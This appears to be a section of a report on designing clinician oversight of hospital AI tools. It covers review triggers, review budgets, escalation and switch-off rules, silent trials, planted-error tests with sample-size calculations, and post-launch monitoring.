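The best evidence for checking some AI results more closely than others comes from the Swedish screening trial, where two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest. But the trial sorted mammograms by the risk of disease, which differs from the risk that the AI is wrong. An AI may confidently give a low score to a scan that shows cancer, and a rule that sends only high scores for review would miss that error.

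*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes choosing which outputs to review based on the model's known weaknesses and on features of the case, such as a rare disease, an unusual presentation or a severely ill patient. It also recommends treating disagreement between the clinician and the AI as a safety signal. These triggers are better suited to limited review time, but a hospital would have to measure what share of the AI's errors they flag.

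The level of checking should also depend on the consequences of an error. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that staff might check administrative output only afterwards, while AI that diagnoses or recommends treatment needs stronger checks before anyone acts on its output. In the peak hour, the doctor could then leave a drafted appointment letter for a later audit and spend her 45 seconds on a drug recommendation.

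Trying to check everything can also discourage reviewers. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and on the AI's known strengths and weaknesses. The workshops didn't involve patients or compare how many errors each approach caught.

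Selective review leaves most outputs unchecked, including any errors the triggers weren't designed to catch. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which concerns AI coaching between therapy sessions, warns that clinicians who review messages ad hoc will probably miss important kinds of failure, but that reviewing every message is impractical and causes errors through fatigue. A hospital could have someone who isn't working the shift check a random sample of the outputs that no trigger selected. If that sample contained many errors, the triggers would need to change.

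### Making each check quick

Cutting a check from 45 to 30 seconds lets a doctor do 12 checks instead of eight in six minutes. Penda's alerts are a useful model because the clinician can check them without having to find the chart or remember the visit.

Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at NYU Langone Health in New York, says in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that clinicians there immediately dismissed alerts they didn't understand. They dismissed fewer once NYU Langone made the reasons quicker to find by showing on the first screen how much each factor had contributed to the recommendation. On its own, the drop may mean that clinicians could check the alerts faster or that they found them more persuasive, including the wrong ones.

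Quick checks can become superficial, and some safeguards deliberately take longer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer or alongside it. One reason is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which wrong AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points even though they had received 20 hours of training in AI.

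If judging first takes 12 percent longer, about the middle of the range in the trial by Everett and colleagues, a 45-second check takes 50 seconds and the doctor can do seven checks instead of eight. To catch as many errors as before, she would have to detect 80 percent of those in the outputs she checked, instead of 70 percent. The evidence that judging first protects against wrong advice is mixed, so a hospital would do better to reserve it for a few high-risk decisions than to require it for every output.

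### Giving the monitoring to people with protected time

A doctor cannot see some problems with an AI, however much time she has. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody can check calibration or fairness at the bedside. Calibration means, for example, that about 20 percent of the patients the AI gives a 20 percent risk develop the condition, and testing it requires results from many patients.

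*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result, a clinical safety officer reviews the emerging pattern, a committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses. The radiologist needs enough time to correct the report and pass on the problem, but doesn't have to work out whether it is part of a trend.

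A separate team can also take over sorting individual alerts, as Duke's monitoring nurses do. Either arrangement takes staff time. Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which has more than 100 AI uses, has a dedicated team called an assurance lab that tests higher-risk AI before launch and monitors it afterwards. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that evaluating a single tool can involve mapping the workflow, designing and running tests, and setting up monitoring.

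Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. If testing each new feature took 40 hours, 12 a month would occupy three full-time staff, leaving them no time to monitor the existing ones. Inova and Mount Sinai now manage this work with a commercial platform, which can't fully automate assurance, and Mount Sinai is testing whether it reduces the labour.

A hospital that protects time for checking AI output also has to make sure its other targets don't discourage checking. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A doctor with six minutes scheduled for checking may still use them to see another patient if the hospital measures her by how many patients she sees.

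### Deciding what happens when the budget runs out

Even a well-designed service will sometimes produce more outputs than its staff can check. If ten high-risk outputs arrive each hour and the doctor can check eight, the backlog grows by two an hour. After four hours, eight are waiting, and a new one will wait about an hour. The hospital has to decide in advance what happens to outputs waiting to be checked, because a doctor who is already behind has no time to work out a policy.

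| Response | Where it fits | Supporting case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the output until someone checks it | Routine letters, notes and screening results | Mammograms that wait in a reading queue | Delay, and work for the next shift |
| Escalate it to another person | Urgent decisions | Duke's nurses, who phone the treating doctor | A second person has to be free |
| Switch the tool off | Output that staff can neither check nor safely ignore | Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts | Patients lose the tool's benefit |

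Holding a sepsis alert for an hour could defeat its purpose, so the rule has to depend on the type of output. Escalation can also fail, because the colleague who takes the overflow may be just as busy. The hospital could keep a senior clinician free for part of each night, but it would have to pay for hours when nothing overflowed.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* would give named people the power to pause the tool. On a night shift, at least one of them has to be in the building or reachable by phone. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that high-risk uses have a rollback plan, set before launch, for returning to an earlier version or working without the tool. A practical rule might let the nurse in charge switch off an alert when more than eight are waiting, but require the safety team's approval to turn it back on.

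Staff also need to know when the tool is off. A doctor who doesn't know that the sepsis alerts have stopped could take their absence as reassuring, as clinicians may have done when predictions were hidden in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

### Testing the plan before launch

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live patient data, but the treating clinicians don't see its output. The hospital can measure the AI's accuracy on its own patients and count the outputs per hour without anyone acting on a mistake. NYU Langone runs silent trials for months at a time, according to TechTarget. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, places the silent trial between technical validation and supervised use.

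Hourly counts matter more than the daily total. If outputs arrive at random and average eight an hour, a doctor with time for eight checks an hour would receive more than she could check in about 41 percent of hours. With time for 12 checks, this would happen in about 6 percent of hours. Real outputs are likely to be more bunched than this, because many patients can arrive together, so the hospital should use its own records to choose the limit.

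A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to a tool's output, because nobody sees it. After this stage, NYU Langone sends live alerts to a small group of physicians. For an emergency department tool, physician leaders receive the alerts and judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. This limits the harm from an early fault, but physician leaders are probably more interested in the tool than the average doctor on the rota. When a tool goes live at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, experienced users work beside their colleagues, which helps people learn the tool but makes the first days unlike later ones.

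The last stage before full release should therefore include nights, peak volume and short staffing, with temporary staff among the users and the project team gone. It could proceed as follows:

1. In a simulator, replay a busy hour from the silent trial with telephone calls and other interruptions. Raise the number of outputs from 8 to 16 and then 24, and measure the catch rate at each level.
2. On the wards, switch the tool on for randomly chosen shifts, including nights and weekends. Compare waiting times, missed diagnoses and time spent on each output with the other shifts.
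3. Include shifts that are already short of staff, without removing anyone to create them. An observer with authority to stop the trial watches for delayed care.
4. Continue for several months, since use in Haifa was still falling after four weeks.

The hospital should set the pass mark before it sees the results, for instance by requiring clinicians on a short-staffed night to catch at least 60 percent of planted errors. If it waits, managers who have already paid for the tool may decide that whatever they measured was good enough.

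Simulation can test workloads that would be too dangerous to create around patients, but it can't replace the ward trial. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt observes that people in a simulator have an hour set aside and know why they are there, whereas on the ward a pager goes off and someone taps them on the shoulder.

American hospitals commonly test AI before they use it, though the depth varies. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews that the Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research conducted with 27 healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations with AI from outside companies, 92 percent said they evaluated it, but only 44 percent of leaders reported a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow was effective, while others meant assessing accuracy,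 bias and safety over time. A hospital could do either without testing the tool on a busy night.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

In a planted-error test, the hospital mixes outputs known to be wrong into a reviewer's work and counts how many the reviewer misses. The simulation in which primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts was a test of this kind.

The safest way to test clinicians with deliberately wrong outputs is to use fictional cases in a simulator. A more realistic test places a fictional patient in the live queue, with software that blocks any order or message and reveals the error as soon as the clinician signs or dismisses the output. A supervisor on the shift should also have a list of the fictional patients. Live-queue tests work for drafted letters and image reading, but not for ward alerts that would send a nurse to an empty bed. A hospital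 should never attach a deliberately wrong output to a real patient's record, because a software fault or an interruption could leave it there.

Several details affect whether the result is believable:

- The planted errors should copy real ones from the silent trial, including omissions. Obvious errors would make the catch rate look too high.
- Correct outputs should go through the same scoring, so that the hospital can see how often reviewers spoil a right answer.
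- Staff should know that tests will take place, but not when. The hospital should use the results to judge the design of the service. If it ranks individuals by them, clinicians may hunt for the planted cases at the expense of real patients.
- The tests should be infrequent. One planted error in every peak hour of the example would raise the share of wrong outputs from 5 to about 9 percent, which might make reviewers more watchful than usual. Each test also uses 45 seconds of the review budget.

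Planting more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* errors, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The table applies this formula to a catch rate of 70 percent.

| Planted errors | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% to 90% |
| 50 | 57% to 83% |
| 81 | 60% to 80% |
| 323 | 65% to 75% |

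A hospital needs about 80 planted errors for a usable estimate in one setting. With only 20, it can't tell a good check from a coin toss. These figures assume that each result is independent, but a careful clinician will tend to catch several errors and a careless one to miss several. If each clinician reviews five errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the hospital needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many, or about 113. At one planted error per shift, 23 clinicians could review that many in five shifts each.

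Comparing day with night requires a larger sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 50 percent in the share of errors caught, a hospital needs about 93 errors in each condition, before any allowance for correlation. Detecting a drop from 70 to 60 percent takes about 356 in each. A single hospital may manage the first comparison, but the second probably requires several hospitals to pool their results.

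The alternative is to look for real errors afterwards. At an error rate of 5 percent, an independent reviewer would have to check about 1,620 outputs to find 81 wrong ones, which would take about 20 hours at 45 seconds each, and she may miss some herself. But because these are errors the AI actually makes, a hospital could use a smaller sample of them to check whether its planted errors are realistic.

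### Monitoring after launch

The share of AI errors that staff catch can change after launch as they get used to the tool, the hospital gets busier or the AI's accuracy drops. A hospital needs to track several measures, because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use by hour of shift | Use falls towards the end of the shift | Clinicians may sensibly skip advice that adds nothing |
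| Response time | Clinicians answer faster than they could have read the output | Easy cases take little time |
| Overrides, with reasons | The same reason recurs, or overrides rise on busy shifts | People in a hurry may choose the first reason on the list |
| Catch rate | It falls at night or at high volume | Planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones |
| Drift | The AI's inputs, scores or accuracy change | The patients may have changed, and the AI may still be right |

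Response time is the easiest measure to connect to the review budget. If the doctor in the example answers all 24 outputs in her six minutes, she spends an average of 15 seconds on each, a third of the time a real check takes. Giving reasons for overrides uses some of the same six minutes. Four reasons at ten seconds each take nearly as long as one of her eight checks, so the hospital might ask for a reason on only a sample of overrides.

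*Complementary Vulnerabilities* also suggests tracking the double-fault rate, the share of cases where the clinician and the AI are both wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the clinician misses 30 percent of those errors, the rate is 1.5 percent. A rise to 3 percent with no change in the AI's accuracy would mean the clinician now misses 60 percent of the AI's errors. To calculate the rate, the hospital would need audits or follow-up to find the right answers.

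*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a system can remain accurate overall while deteriorating in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. It therefore recommends tracking results by subgroup, along with the number of false positives and the further tests they cause.

A new version of an AI needs new checks even if the developer intended an improvement. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden designed a framework for this called AEGIS. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, AEGIS uses preset rules to decide whether to approve a new version, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can signal a problem with the version already in use. AEGIS doesn't measure how well clinicians use the new version, so a hospital would also have to repeat its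 planted-error test if the update changed the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

Published monitoring often leaves out the quality of the output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a project that followed an AI scribe across 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits. The project measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. Mayo Clinic reviews adoption 90 days after launch, including whether individual clinicians return to the tool, what they say about it and which problems they report to the help desk. These checks could detect a decline like the one in Haifa, but a clinician who uses the tool every day may still be signing drafts without reading them.

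The measures also have to lead to changes. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* advises looking for evidence that reviewers' findings have altered the system's thresholds or responses. A hospital could set an action for each warning sign, such as cutting the number of alerts if the catch rate at night falls below 60 percent.

### Whether oversight continues after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in which none of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering governance from initial design to maintenance.

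Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes beyond this result. His short article doesn't name the review or explain how the reviewers chose the studies. A paper about building a tool may also leave out what the hospital did later. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, another review, found that papers report staff involvement inconsistently and selectively. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports complete, finding no such mechanism among them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all deployments having one.

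Still, the finding fits other evidence that monitoring is underdeveloped. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. The only guideline it identified gave limited advice on what to measure and how to analyse it. A hospital that wants to monitor its clinicians' catch rate has few established methods to copy.

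Some hospital leaders doubt that individual review can be the main safeguard. Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, told a conference that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are too few of them to do it. Pfeffer said on the same panel that physicians will not check every summary and citation, and that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every case. These are the opinions of two executives, and the Becker's Hospital Review article includes no measurements from their hospitals. But the rules rely on services like theirs to provide careful review, and if they are right, clinicians don't check everything even when a policy requires it.

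### Which principles trials have tested

Only some of these design principles have been the subject of an experiment, and most of the rest are inferences from cases and arithmetic.

| Principle | Basis |
|---|---|
| Send more reading to high-risk cases | Tested in a randomised trial of breast screening |
| Alert clinicians in the background as they work | Tested in randomised studies at Penda, with better-rated notes but no proven benefit to patients |
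| Have clinicians judge first | Tested in several experiments, with mixed results |
| Show the basis for the output | Heatmaps tested in an experiment, with little benefit |
| Drop outputs nobody can act on | Inferred from alert records, a simulation and staffing problems |
| Give monitoring to a separate team | Inferred mainly from Duke's experience |
| Hold, escalate or switch off when the budget runs out | Inferred from Michigan's pause and from queues |
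| Limit outputs to what staff can check | Inferred from arithmetic |

The principles that have been tested still need to be studied under time pressure. Most radiologists in the Swedish trial were experienced, and Penda's studies tested the alerts as a package and didn't compare quiet and crowded shifts. The experiments on judging first and on heatmaps took place away from patients.

Planted-error and peak-load tests measure oversight, so they would reduce harm only if the hospital acted on a poor result. The review budget is the most important idea here that hasn't been tested directly. A health system with many wards could test it by randomly choosing which wards limit their AI outputs to the number that staff can check, then comparing catch rates, delays and harm to patients on the busiest nights. It would need to watch the wards with a limit closely for patients whom a suppressed output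 would have helped.
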